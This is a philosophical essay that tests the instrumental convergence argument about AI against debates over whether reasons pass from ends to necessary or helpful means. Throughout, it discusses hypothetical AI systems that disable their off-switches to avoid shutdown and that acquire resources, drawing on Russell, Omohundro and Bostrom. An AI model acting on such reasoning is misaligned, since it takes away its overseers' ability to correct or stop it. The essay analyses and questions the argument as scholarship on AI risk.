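# The transfer of reasons to necessary means, and the instrumental convergence argument about AI

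## The argument and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, above all staying in operation and acquiring resources. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use it to support the worry that a machine with a harmless task might resist shutdown. The thesis seems to draw on an older idea in the philosophy of action, that someone who has a reason to achieve something has a reason to do what achieving it requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard illustration, a robot that fetches coffee. In workshop slides put online by the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he makes the general claim that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch, and then writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're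 dead."

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the argument at more length, in a passage that Conitzer (2026) reproduces in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent robot sent to fetch coffee will understand that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. The objective of fetching coffee therefore creates, "as a necessary subgoal, the objective of disabling the off-switch". Russell says the same of machines that cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi, and of machines with "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer stresses the "more or less", which matters for his proposal to give an AI system the primary goal of shutting down, since a system with that goal has no reason to disable its off-switch.

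In slides on the Vienna University of Technology's website, Russell reduced the robot's reasoning to three lines: it must fetch the coffee; it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead; therefore it must disable its off-switch. This short argument already uses most of the terms in the debate.

Delivering the coffee is the robot's end, or goal. Philosophers of action mostly write "end" and AI researchers "goal". A means is whatever helps to bring the end about, and a necessary means, or prerequisite, is something without which the agent will not achieve the end. Staying on until the coffee arrives is a necessary means. Disabling the switch is necessary only if someone would otherwise press it, so calling it a "necessary subgoal", as Russell does, requires a further premise about what the people nearby will do.

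It also needs a premise about how sure the robot is of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game (2016)* models the story formally, with a human who can press a robot's off-switch and a robot that can disable it. A robot that takes its reward function (the rule that scores outcomes) for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot has an incentive to preserve the switch only if it is uncertain how good the outcome would be and treats the human's choice as evidence about that.

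A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues to achieve another goal. If the robot has no purpose beyond the coffee, the coffee is its final goal and staying switched on is an instrumental one.

The "must" in Russell's three lines expresses an ought, which is stronger than a reason. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action and that other considerations can outweigh. What an agent ought to do is what the balance of all its reasons supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that someone can have a reason to do something without it being true that they ought to do it. For example, a person on the way to get coffee has a reason to keep walking, but ought to stop if a child has fallen in the road. So "I must fetch the coffee, therefore I must disable the switch"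 transfers an ought from end to means, while the more cautious version transfers only a reason.

Having a reason also differs from being coherent. Means-end coherence requires an agent not to intend an end while refusing to intend what they believe they must intend to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a certain button to do it. Intending to press the button would make his attitudes coherent, but whether he has any reason to press it depends on where reasons come from. He has one if reasons come from an agent's strongest desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of those desires.

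### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the first full statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and used a chess robot as his example. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he described an intelligent system as one that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. He argued that such a system will try to improve itself, and that to do so safely it will model itself and make its goals explicit. He also argued that it will approximate an economically rational agent and preserve its utility function, which represents how desirable it finds each outcome. Finally,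 he argued that it will protect itself, because a chess robot can't play chess once it is turned off, and that it will acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these serve almost any goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed five instrumental goals:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
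- cognitive enhancement
- technological perfection
- resource acquisition

He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do so. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances" that the agent achieves its goal, for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

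Bostrom's condition, that a means "increase the chances" of achieving a goal, is weaker than necessity. Let *G* be the achievement of the goal and *M* a necessary means to it. The goal fails without *M*, so P(*G* | not *M*) = 0, and it follows that P(*G* | *M*) = P(*G*) / P(*M*). This is higher than P(*G*) whenever the goal has some chance and *M* is not already certain, so in those cases a necessary means always raises the goal's chances. But a means can raise the chances without being necessary. Suppose the coffee robot succeeds 90% of the time if it stays on and never if it goes off, and a spare battery would raise the 90% to 95%. The battery meets Bostrom's condition, but the robot can succeed without it.

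Omohundro's examples include both necessary means and merely helpful ones. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that the chess robot "needs" computation to run its algorithms but "would benefit from" extra money for chess books and tutors. The one-line versions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) divide in the same way, since being turned off means playing *no* chess, while having more resources helps the robot play *better* chess. The difference matters because philosophers who discuss how reasons pass from ends to means have most often stated their principles for necessary means. Such a principle might apply to avoiding being turned off but not to acquiring extra money.

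Both statements rest on a view about which goals an intelligent system could have, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a very intelligent agent could still lack whatever else full rationality or moral understanding may require. He compared the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but he did not rely on that view. Even if beliefs could motivate action, the thesis could hold as long as some standing desire could be strong enough to override those motives. The thesis counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to have benevolent goals. It covers only which combinations of intelligence and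 goals are possible, so it cannot be used to predict which goals developers will produce.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from a goal to resistance and acquisition runs as follows.

1. An agent with a goal has a reason to achieve it.
2. Achieving the goal requires survival and resources, or at least they help.
3. The reason for the goal passes to whatever the goal requires, or to whatever helps.
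4. That reason prevails over any reasons against, so the agent acts on it.
5. All this holds for nearly every goal.

None of these authors states the argument in quite this form, and some would say they don't need all of it. The closest published reconstruction is in Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. His first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. An action promotes a goal when it serves that goal, but philosophers disagree about what this relation is. His second premise is that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and attacks the second. The conclusion of his reconstruction is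 about what an agent has a reason to do, and the reconstruction does not use step 4.

The pattern is much older than AI, and philosophers have mostly used it to reach pleasant conclusions. Sharadin gives several examples. On a common reading, Kant argued that agents with limited powers will sometimes need the help of others, whatever their goals are, and so have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls held that a rational person would want certain primary goods whatever their conception of a good life, and he used these goods to work out which principles of justice people would choose. Bostrom's argument applies the same pattern to AI. Kant's conclusion depends on the limits of human powers, so it would not apply to a machine that could get everything it needed alone.

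### What an agent has reason to do, and what it will do

The argument can be read as a claim that nearly any agent has some reason to stay in operation and to gather resources. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are enough to support that claim. The argument can also be read as a prediction that such agents will do these things, which requires step 4 as well.

Bostrom meant the argument as a prediction based on agents' reasons. He writes in his abstract that agents "will pursue similar intermediary goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so". He added that this method of prediction works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. He seems right about recognition, but an agent can recognise a reason and still have better reasons to do something else.

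Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's definition into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. He observes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much an agent will pursue. Thorstad hopes for a monthly salary, which is far less than control over humanity, and arguments for catastrophe need agents to seek something close to such control.

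Omohundro's robot has no such scruples because its utility function counts only games of chess. It maximises expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and Omohundro remarks that nothing in the function gives murder a negative weight. In an agent like that, the reason competes only with other ways of getting more chess, so step 4 needs almost no further support. How much the example tells us about AI systems depends on whether they resemble the chess robot, with its single simple goal, or Thorstad outside the bank. Omohundro's definition already included the qualification "unless explicitly counteracted", but his paper does not separate the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of the paper, distinguishes the two and finds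 that the paper is strong evidence for the first, while the second needs more assumptions.

A better alternative can also defeat a reason to take a particular means. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket or a $400 one. The $20,000 ticket serves the traveller's goal better than staying at home, but the traveller still shouldn't buy it. On this account, predicting that agents will adopt a strategy requires showing that no other strategy serves most goals better. A strictly necessary means has no such rivals, because the goal can't be reached without it, though its drawbacks can still outweigh the value of the goal.

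Arbital also treats convergence claims as claims about most possible goals, not forecasts of what any laboratory will build, since developers might deliberately build a system that is an exception. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly treats convergence as one premise in a longer argument about risk. He writes that getting from a default tendency to a catastrophe requires two more premises: that developers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency out before they deploy a system, and that a system with superhuman abilities which valued power would be catastrophically dangerous. Someone could accept all five steps and reject either of these premises.

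Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Philosophers use cases and principles to test whether having a goal gives an agent a reason, and whether that reason passes to the means (steps 1 and 3). Mathematical proofs can establish how widely survival or resources serve different goals (steps 2 and 5), given stated assumptions about the agent and its situation. Researchers can use experiments to test whether particular AI systems resist shutdown or gather resources, and records of ordinary use to check whether systems do so outside experiments. In both cases, the behaviour alone does not settle whether the system acted for the sake of its goal.

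## Reasons for an end and its necessary means

Step 3 of the argument is that the reason for a goal passes to whatever the goal requires. This is easiest to defend when the means is strictly necessary, because giving up the means then amounts to giving up the goal. Philosophers have argued about such transmission principles for decades, mostly without considering AI, using test cases that involve a college vote, a theatre ticket and an unwritten book review. A reason can "pass to the means" in several ways, and some of the resulting principles are much easier to defend than others.

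### Raz's facilitative principle

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed what he called the facilitative principle in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). Suppose someone has a reason to be in Oxford, and no competing reason defeats it. They could drive, catch a train or a bus, or ask a friend for a lift. According to the principle, they have a reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of these plans. There is a reason for each plan, but once they have reached Oxford by one of them, there is no reason to carry out another.

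Raz's simplest argument is that it is good to make worthwhile actions possible, and that we have reason to do what is good. He admits that this may look question-begging, so he adds an example. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child even though doing so is not one of her ends, and Raz thinks it makes no sense to say that she has this reason but no reason to buy food. He also gives the example of Betty, who moves to the city with the richer cultural life. Anyone can understand her choice, even if she only ever goes to modern dance, and Raz infers from this that the wider range of activities is a reason for the move, whatever her present ends are. He denies that merely adopting an end creates a reason to pursue it, so the principle concerns ends worth pursuing.

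The principle has several limits. A reason for an end does not transfer to the means if better options defeat it. Suppose three films, A, B and C, are worth seeing, there is time for only one, and A and B are both better choices than C. There is a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but none to buy one for C. A step must also be able to help achieve the end. Someone who has a reason to visit their grandmother on Easter Island today has no reason to buy a plane ticket if a strike has grounded the planes. The reason for the means can be stronger or weaker than the reason for the end, because a plan may have benefits and drawbacks of its own. Raz also holds that the reason to take a single step within a plan depends on having adopted the plan.

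Raz goes further in a footnote, where he says that if it is certain that someone will not do the worthwhile thing, they have no reason to prepare for it, even if they could do it. If it were certain that Annabel would never feed her child, this claim would remove her reason to buy food, which is close to the result that Raz found senseless. His example avoids the problem because Annabel does feed the child when its crying disturbs her. Later writers disagreed about whether an agent's own future failure can cancel a reason, a question Raz passes over in the footnote.

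### Three principles about necessary means

Raz's principle covers all workable plans. Most other writers have concentrated on steps that no workable plan can leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three simple principles about them, which Green Werkmäster (2019), in *Normative Transmission and Necessary Means*, discusses under these names:

- Ought Necessity: if someone ought to achieve an end, they ought to take any necessary means to it.
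- Strong Necessity: if someone has a reason to achieve an end, they have an equally strong reason to take any necessary means to it.
- Weak Necessity: if someone has a reason to achieve an end, they have some reason to take any necessary means to it.

Ought Necessity fits the way people ordinarily plan. Suppose you ought to see your doctor today and can't without taking the day off work. It seems to follow that you ought to take the day off. White uses this example in *Transmission Failures* (2017) and calls the view behind it "intuitive and pleasingly simple", although he rejects it. An adviser who agreed that you ought to go and that you can't go without missing work, but told you not to miss work, would be giving you advice you couldn't follow.

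The argument for Strong Necessity starts from the premise that a reason for one option is an equally strong reason against any option incompatible with it. If Radiohead and Portishead are playing on the same evening, a reason to see Radiohead is just as strong a reason not to see Portishead. Achieving an end is likewise incompatible with skipping a necessary means to it. So if seeing the doctor requires taking the day off, a reason to see the doctor is an equally strong reason not to go to work, and therefore to take the day off. Benjamin Kiesewetter gave this argument in a 2015 article and restated it in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* (2018).

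If this argument works, it also explains Ought Necessity. Anything that counts against taking the day off counts equally against seeing the doctor, since you can't see the doctor without taking the day off. So if the reasons for seeing the doctor outweigh all the reasons against it, they also outweigh the reasons against taking the day off.

Weak Necessity makes the weakest claim of the three. It accounts for Annabel's reason to buy food, but it allows that reason to be weaker than her reason for the end. Anyone who accepts Strong Necessity must also accept Weak Necessity, but someone could accept Weak Necessity and reject the other two.

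### The old don

A college can change its policy only by unanimous vote, and one old don votes against every change. There is a reason to improve the policy, and killing the don is a necessary means to doing so. Weak Necessity therefore implies that there is some reason to kill him, and Strong Necessity implies that this reason is as strong as the reason to improve the policy. Some philosophers find even the weaker conclusion unacceptable.

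Ought Necessity does not have this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the fact that better policy would require a murder is a strong reason against pursuing better policy. So it isn't true that anyone ought to improve the policy, and Ought Necessity doesn't imply that anyone ought to commit the murder. Raz's principle seems to avoid the problem in the same way, because it applies only to undefeated reasons.

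The usual defence of Weak Necessity is that there is a reason to kill the don, and it merely sounds odd to mention it. Mark Schroeder worked out this reply in the most detail. When people say there is a reason to do something, they normally suggest that the reason is weighty enough to affect the decision. Saying there is a reason to kill the don therefore suggests that the murder is worth considering. That suggestion is false, but the statement can still be true.

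Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, give two objections to this reply. The first is that it often doesn't sound odd to mention heavily outweighed reasons. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reasons to save one other painting, yet it is natural to say that there is a reason to save the one. The second is that the oddness can remain even after a speaker cancels the misleading suggestion. In their example, a president with a mild headache could end it by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even if everyone agrees beforehand that "a reason" may mean one far too weak to matter, it still seems wrong to say that the headache gives the president a reason to launch. Their target is a broader principle that covers every means to an end, and launching is not a necessary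 means, since the president could take a pill instead. But the objections are about how people use the word "reason", so they apply to the don as well.

Someone could instead redescribe the end and say there was only ever a reason to improve the policy without killing anyone. Kiesewetter and Gertken think this fails as a general strategy, because every reason would then need a long qualification excluding ineffective, wasteful and objectionable means.

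In discussing a different case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if an act is never worth doing, however little counts against it, there was probably no reason to do it. This test favours Weak Necessity here. Suppose that the only way to get round the don were to give him a generous retirement package, a long holiday at the college's expense, or just lunch. The college should do it if the means is mild enough, which is what we would expect if there had been a reason all along and the wrongness of murder had outweighed it. The test isn't conclusive, since lunch and murder are different acts and there might be a reason for one and none for the other. Still, it makes it defensible to believe that there is a reason to murder the don, though a hopelessly outweighed one.

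### The theatre ticket

Suppose a play is worth seeing, you need a ticket to get in, and you don't intend to go. Weak Necessity implies that you still have a reason to buy a ticket. Green Werkmäster lists this as one of the two main objections to the idea that reasons pass to necessary means. The other is that the principles give the wrong result for means that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the ticket, since you also have to turn up.

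The case counts against Weak Necessity and therefore against Strong Necessity too. It counts against Ought Necessity only if you ought to see the play, and seeing a play is usually optional. White discusses such optional ends in a later paper, *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020). He argues that when several worthwhile ends are permissible but incompatible, the choice of means should follow the choice of end, and that a necessary but insufficient means is pointless for someone who doesn't intend the end.

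A wasted ticket is a much smaller matter than murder, but it is the harder case for Weak Necessity.

Lowering the cost does not answer this objection, because there seems to be no reason to pick up even a free ticket if you are certain not to use it. If there is a small chance that you will change your mind, you have a small reason to pick it up. This fits the fact that taking a necessary means raises the chance of achieving an end only when the end has some chance of being achieved. A defender can restrict Weak Necessity to ends that the agent might still achieve, as Raz's footnote does, or insist that the ticket is pointless only because of your own choice, which you remain free to change. Green Werkmäster argues that both objections can be met, and that earlier replies relied on rejecting premises that the objectors were unlikely to give up.

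### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known case in 1986. An editor has asked Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he ought to review it. He can't do so without accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he very probably will write the review if he accepts.

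Invented values illustrate the difference: 10 for a finished review, −5 for accepting without writing, and 0 for declining. If *p* is the chance of writing after accepting, the expected value of accepting is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*).

| | Chance of writing | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrastinate | 10% | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Dispatch | 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

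Accepting is better than declining only if the chance of writing the review is above one in three. So Dispatch should accept, and it looks as if Procrastinate should decline. That is a counterexample to Ought Necessity, because Procrastinate ought to write the review and accepting is necessary for writing it.

Strong Necessity fails too, if the judgement is right. It would give both professors a reason of strength 10 to accept, since a review by either is worth 10. Subtracting Procrastinate's expected loss of 4.5 would leave a balance of 5.5 in favour of accepting. The table's figure of −3.5 counts only a tenth of that reason, which is a strength of 1. Weak Necessity is consistent with the judgement, because a reason of strength 1 is still some reason.

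### Does Procrastinate really ought to decline?

The judgement that Procrastinate should decline fits actualism, the view that what someone ought to do can depend on what they will in fact do. Possibilists hold that it depends only on what the person can do. Procrastinate can accept and then write, so possibilists think he ought to accept, regardless of his laziness. Actualists agree that he ought to write the review, but think he also ought to decline the commission, although he can't do both. He can still do everything he ought to, because if he were going to accept and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

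Kiesewetter's 2015 article argues against this pair of oughts. He argues that the counterexamples to Ought Necessity rest on actualism, and that actualism conflicts with a principle of joint satisfiability: if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they can do both. He means the "ought" with which a person concludes their deliberation about what to do. If two incompatible oughts could both be true in that sense, the person would still have to ask which one to act on.

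Kiesewetter later gave a more detailed version of the argument, which starts from the premise that believing the truth about what you can and ought to do should never make you irrational. Suppose you believe that you ought to write the review, that you ought to decline it, and that you can't do both. Then you either fail to intend something you believe you ought to do, or intend two things you believe to be incompatible. Both are irrational, so the beliefs can't all be true.

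Joint satisfiability rules out the claim that Procrastinate ought to decline, but it does not by itself prove Ought Necessity, because he might have no obligation either way. To argue for Ought Necessity, Kiesewetter used the principle from the Radiohead example, that a reason for one option is an equally strong reason against any incompatible option.

Kiesewetter also had to explain why it seems sensible for Procrastinate to decline. He and White discuss this using a version of John Broome's doctor example. You ought to see the doctor and are free to go, but if you take the day off, you will sit at home feeling anxious, which is worse than going to work. Kiesewetter suggests that you ought to make sure that you don't take the day off without seeing the doctor. You can comply by seeing the doctor or by going to work. So someone who goes to work gets something right, even though they ought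 to have taken the day off and kept the appointment.

White replies that this conditional ought is trivial. If you ought to see the doctor, you equally ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you wear a tinfoil hat, because seeing the doctor satisfies that requirement too. But someone who skips the appointment gets nothing right by wearing the hat. White concludes that the conditional ought doesn't explain why a wasted day off is worse than a day at work.

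Kiesewetter answers that the tinfoil argument relies on the doubtful assumption that someone who ought to do a thing ought to do whatever it implies. On that assumption, anyone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. Actualists also can't use the assumption. They accept that you ought to take the day off and see the doctor, so the assumption would commit them to saying that you ought to take the day off, which they deny. This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality. But Kiesewetter is still committed to the verdict that started the dispute, that someone who will certainly waste the day ought to take it off.

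White argues that the person in Broome's example is already irrational, because they aren't doing what they judge they ought to do. Their belief that they should go to work is a response to that failure, not its cause. If they firmly intended to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that they should go to work. White therefore accepts joint satisfiability only in a qualified form, which allows two oughts to conflict if one of them holds only because the person won't comply with the other.

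Kiesewetter objects that the example doesn't depend on weakness of will. Someone might not believe that they ought to see the doctor, and a wasted day off would be no more sensible for them. He adds that a belief can be a response to one failure of rationality and the source of another. As long as the person holds both beliefs, they must either ignore one of them or form incompatible intentions.

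White also gives two counterexamples to the Radiohead principle. In the first, someone has four equally good ways of achieving an end and needs only one. Three are compatible with each other, but the fourth is incompatible with all of them. The principle yields three reasons against the fourth option and only one against each of the others, so it would rule out the fourth, which is absurd. In the second, a country doctor can attend only one of two births and has more reason to attend the riskier one, but she goes home to bed instead. The needs of the patient at higher risk do nothing to justify her neglect of the other patient. White infers that a reason for one option counts against another only if the person would give up the second option for the sake of the first. In Broome's example, then, the reason to see the doctor supports a day off only if you would take it in order to see the doctor.

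Kiesewetter accepts that the conclusion about the four options is absurd. He argues that the three reasons against the fourth option all derive from the same end, so their weights don't add together. But he raises a related problem, in which two counters sell tickets for a Talking Heads reunion and buying at one rules out buying at the other. Intuitively, that is no reason against buying at either. He therefore limits the principle to reasons that a person can't ignore without some loss. A person can ignore the reason to buy at counter A without loss, because counter B is just as good. But ignoring a reason for a necessary means to something worthwhile in itself always involves some loss, so he thinks the revised principle still supports Ought Necessity. He replies to the country doctor case that the doctor can't be acting on her reason to help the first patient, since she knows she won't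 help. On his view, her reason can exist without justifying a decision that she makes on other grounds.

Neither side has a decisive argument. Kiesewetter is more convincing about the person deciding whether to accept and write, because "I won't write it anyway" sounds like an excuse coming from that person. The actualist verdict is more convincing for the editor, who has to predict what Procrastinate will do and would be wise to ask Dispatch. White claims only that weakness of will and similar failures can stop an ought from passing to the means, and does not defend actualism as a general theory.

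### What survives, and what it gives the AI argument

Kiesewetter and Gertken describe as "plausible and widely accepted" the view that a reason for an end gives some reason for the necessary means. They describe as more controversial the view that this reason is as strong as the reason for the end. Recent work often takes some form of transmission for granted. Brunero, in *The Primacy of the Practical* (2024), uses it as a model for deriving reasons to intend an action from reasons to perform it. In his survey *Instrumental Reasons* (2018), Niko Kolodny argues against principles framed in terms of necessary or sufficient means and proposes a broader one, General Transmission. Kiesewetter counts Kolodny among those who think there is a reason to take just about any means to something worthwhile. So Kolodny, though a leading critic of the necessity principles, would allow that necessary means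 usually inherit some reason.

This supports step 3 for survival. If a coffee robot has a reason to deliver the coffee, and can't do so once switched off, then it has some reason to stay on until it delivers. The strength of that reason depends on what would happen if it stayed on. A robot with a 90% chance of success is in Dispatch's position. If the lift is broken and its chance is 1%, staying on makes delivery only slightly more likely, and even a small drawback could outweigh the reason. An agent that maximises expected utility automatically discounts for a low chance of success, so predictions about it don't depend on whether Kiesewetter or White is right about "ought".

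The surviving principle does not support Russell's "must". Even if Ought Necessity is true, it can be used in reverse, as the old don shows. If fetching the coffee requires disabling the off-switch, someone who thinks the robot ought not to disable it can conclude that the robot ought not to fetch the coffee. Omohundro's single-minded chess robot would not reason this way. Other reasons block the inference to "must", and Weak Necessity implies nothing about whether an agent has them or how strong they are.

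The principle also covers fewer actions than the AI argument needs. The robot has to stay on, but instead of disabling the switch it could ask people to wait, or be quick. Like buying a ticket at counter A, disabling the switch is therefore helpful but not necessary. To show that the robot has a reason to disable the switch or acquire extra resources, the argument needs a principle about means that help without being necessary.

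Finally, on Kiesewetter and Gertken's account, an instrumental reason ceases once the agent has done what it was a reason to do. Once a robot has delivered its one cup of coffee, that goal gives it no further reason to stay switched on, but a robot whose goal is to play as much good chess as possible never reaches that point.

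## Means that help without being necessary

Most of the money, energy and computing power in the instrumental convergence argument is helpful but not necessary, like the coffee robot's spare battery. The simplest principle that would extend step 3 to such means is what Kiesewetter and Gertken call Liberal Transmission: if someone has a final reason to achieve an end, and an action is a means to that end, they have a reason to perform the action. A reason to achieve an end is final if it does not derive from that end's being a means to something else.

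Niko Kolodny, Matthew Bedke and Jonathan Way have all proposed principles close to this one. If the principle is true, step 3 of the AI argument needs little further support, since batteries, money and a disabled switch can all help in getting the coffee. But the principle also implies reasons for many other things.

### Too many reasons

Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and lunch is on the table. Eating it or killing yourself would prevent the hunger, so Liberal Transmission implies that you have a reason to kill yourself. John Broome, who devised the case, thinks you plainly have no such reason. Kiesewetter and Gertken add the case of someone who has promised a friend a birthday surprise and could keep the promise by cutting off a hand and giving it to him. Their case of the president with the headache and the nuclear missile is of the same kind.

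Defenders can say, as they do about the old don, that the reason exists but other reasons far outweigh it. That is harder to accept about hunger as a reason for suicide. Getting round the don is the only way to improve college policy, so anyone who denies that there is a reason to do it has to explain what happened to the reason to improve the policy. Denying that hunger is a reason for suicide requires no such explanation, because a hungry person can eat instead.

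In another counterexample, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. Drug 2 would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. Giving Drug 2 would therefore help to relieve the pain, although Drug 1 would have relieved it anyway. However little effort or expense it took to give Drug 2, the doctor still shouldn't bother, which suggests that there is no reason to give it, rather than a reason that the effort or expense outweighs. By the same test, there did seem to be a reason to get round the don, since an easy enough way of doing so would be worth taking.

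Unlike a necessary means, an extra resource can easily be superfluous in this way. A robot that finds another battery when it already has everything it needs is in the same position as the doctor.

Further trouble comes from applying transmission principles more than once. Kenny has a reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has a reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means to baking a loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. Ryan Millsap, who came up with this example, also found a short proof that there is a reason to do anything whatever, if reasons pass both to necessary means and to sufficient ones:

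1. There is a reason to do E.
2. Doing E or F is a necessary means to doing E, since nobody can do E without doing E or F.
3. So there is a reason to do E or F.
4. Doing F is a sufficient means to doing E or F.
5. So there is a reason to do F.

Let E be baking a loaf and F be burning down the bakery, and the reason to bake becomes a reason for arson.

The restriction to final reasons blocks both arguments. Kenny's final reason is to bake the loaf and the cake, and neither a giant loaf nor arson helps with that. The AI argument has to respect the same restriction. If a machine wants money for electricity, and electricity for computation, the money must help with its final goal and not just with getting electricity. Collecting batteries all afternoon while the coffee goes cold doesn't help a robot whose final goal is to serve coffee, just as the giant loaf doesn't help Kenny.

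### Requiring a means to raise the chances

An obvious way to exclude superfluous means is to count something as a means only if it makes the end more likely. *Probabilizing the end* (Stegenga 2012) develops this idea. In the simplest version, a reason passes from an end *E* to a means *M* if and only if P(*E* | *M*) > P(*E*). This is also the natural reading of Bostrom's phrase "increase the chances". Drug 2 fails the test because relief was already certain. Studying also fails it in Stegenga's example of Brainy Beth, who does well in every exam without studying.

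Kolodny suggested a weaker condition, P(*E* | *M*) > 0, alongside a separate requirement that the means help to bring about the end. Stegenga replies that the weaker condition on its own excludes almost nothing. Someone who drinks a lot of whiskey and gets into a barfight will probably still live past midnight, but the barfight is not a means to living past midnight.

Stegenga's preferred measure is the likelihood ratio, P(*M* | *E*) / P(*M* | not *E*). Suppose 80% of people who lose weight (*E*) have been exercising (*M*), and so have 60% of those who don't lose weight. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. A reason passes to the means when the ratio is above 1, and it passes more strongly as the ratio rises. The probabilities must come from cases that are alike in other relevant respects. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes it too. They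 might therefore lower the rate of thrombosis among women overall while raising the risk for a nun, who wouldn't get pregnant anyway. A means that helps most agents achieve a goal may be useless or harmful to a particular agent with the same goal.

According to Stegenga, the likelihood ratio also gives the right verdict on Broome's case, where the simpler test fails. This can't be correct, because the two tests always agree about whether a reason passes. By Bayes' theorem, P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E*) = P(*M* | *E*) / P(*M*). Since P(*M*) is a weighted average of P(*M* | *E*) and P(*M* | not *E*), P(*M* | *E*) is above P(*M*) exactly when it is above P(*M* | not *E*). Killing yourself rules out hunger this afternoon, so it passes both tests. Stegenga gets the opposite result by counting people who die for other ends, such as political protest, among those who fail to avoid hunger, although they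 aren't hungry afterwards either.

So a probability condition excludes superfluous means but still allows objectionable ones. It does little to ease worries about AI, which are about means that would work and that people would object to.

### Managing without Liberal Transmission

Kiesewetter and Gertken reject Liberal Transmission and replace it with two more modest principles. According to Optimal Means Transmission, a final reason for an end gives a reason for any necessary part of an optimal way of achieving it. They don't define "optimal", but they intend it to cover how well a plan works, how much effort it takes and how it fits with the person's other final reasons. Under Generic Instrumental Reason, someone with a final reason for an end has a reason to take means to it. This is a reason to do something of that general type, and it doesn't imply a reason for each particular way of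 doing it.

Kiesewetter and Gertken then argue that these principles explain the cases that seemed to require Liberal Transmission. Suppose you can rescue someone on an island either by taking a boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours. There is surely more reason to swim than to do nothing, which seems to imply that there is some reason to swim. They answer that "more reason" often means "preferable, all things considered". For example, there is more reason to touch your nose than to kill someone, even if there is no reason to touch your nose. Swimming is preferable to doing nothing because you have a reason to take some means or other of rescuing the person, and doing nothing goes against that reason.

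Another argument, which Kiesewetter and Gertken trace to Raz, is that people who knowingly take a means to a worthwhile end are acting for a reason, so there must be a reason for what they do. Kiesewetter and Gertken respond with Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. It had decisive reason to eat one of the piles but no decisive reason to eat the left-hand one. It could still have eaten the left-hand pile in order to do what it had decisive reason to do. Similarly, the president who launches the missile to cure his headache acts for a reason, although on their view he has no reason to launch it.

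The point about the ass is convincing. The treatment of the swimmer has a drawback, since it implies that someone swimming for hours to save a life has no reason specifically to swim. Still, that seems easier to accept than the claim that you have a reason to cut off your hand.

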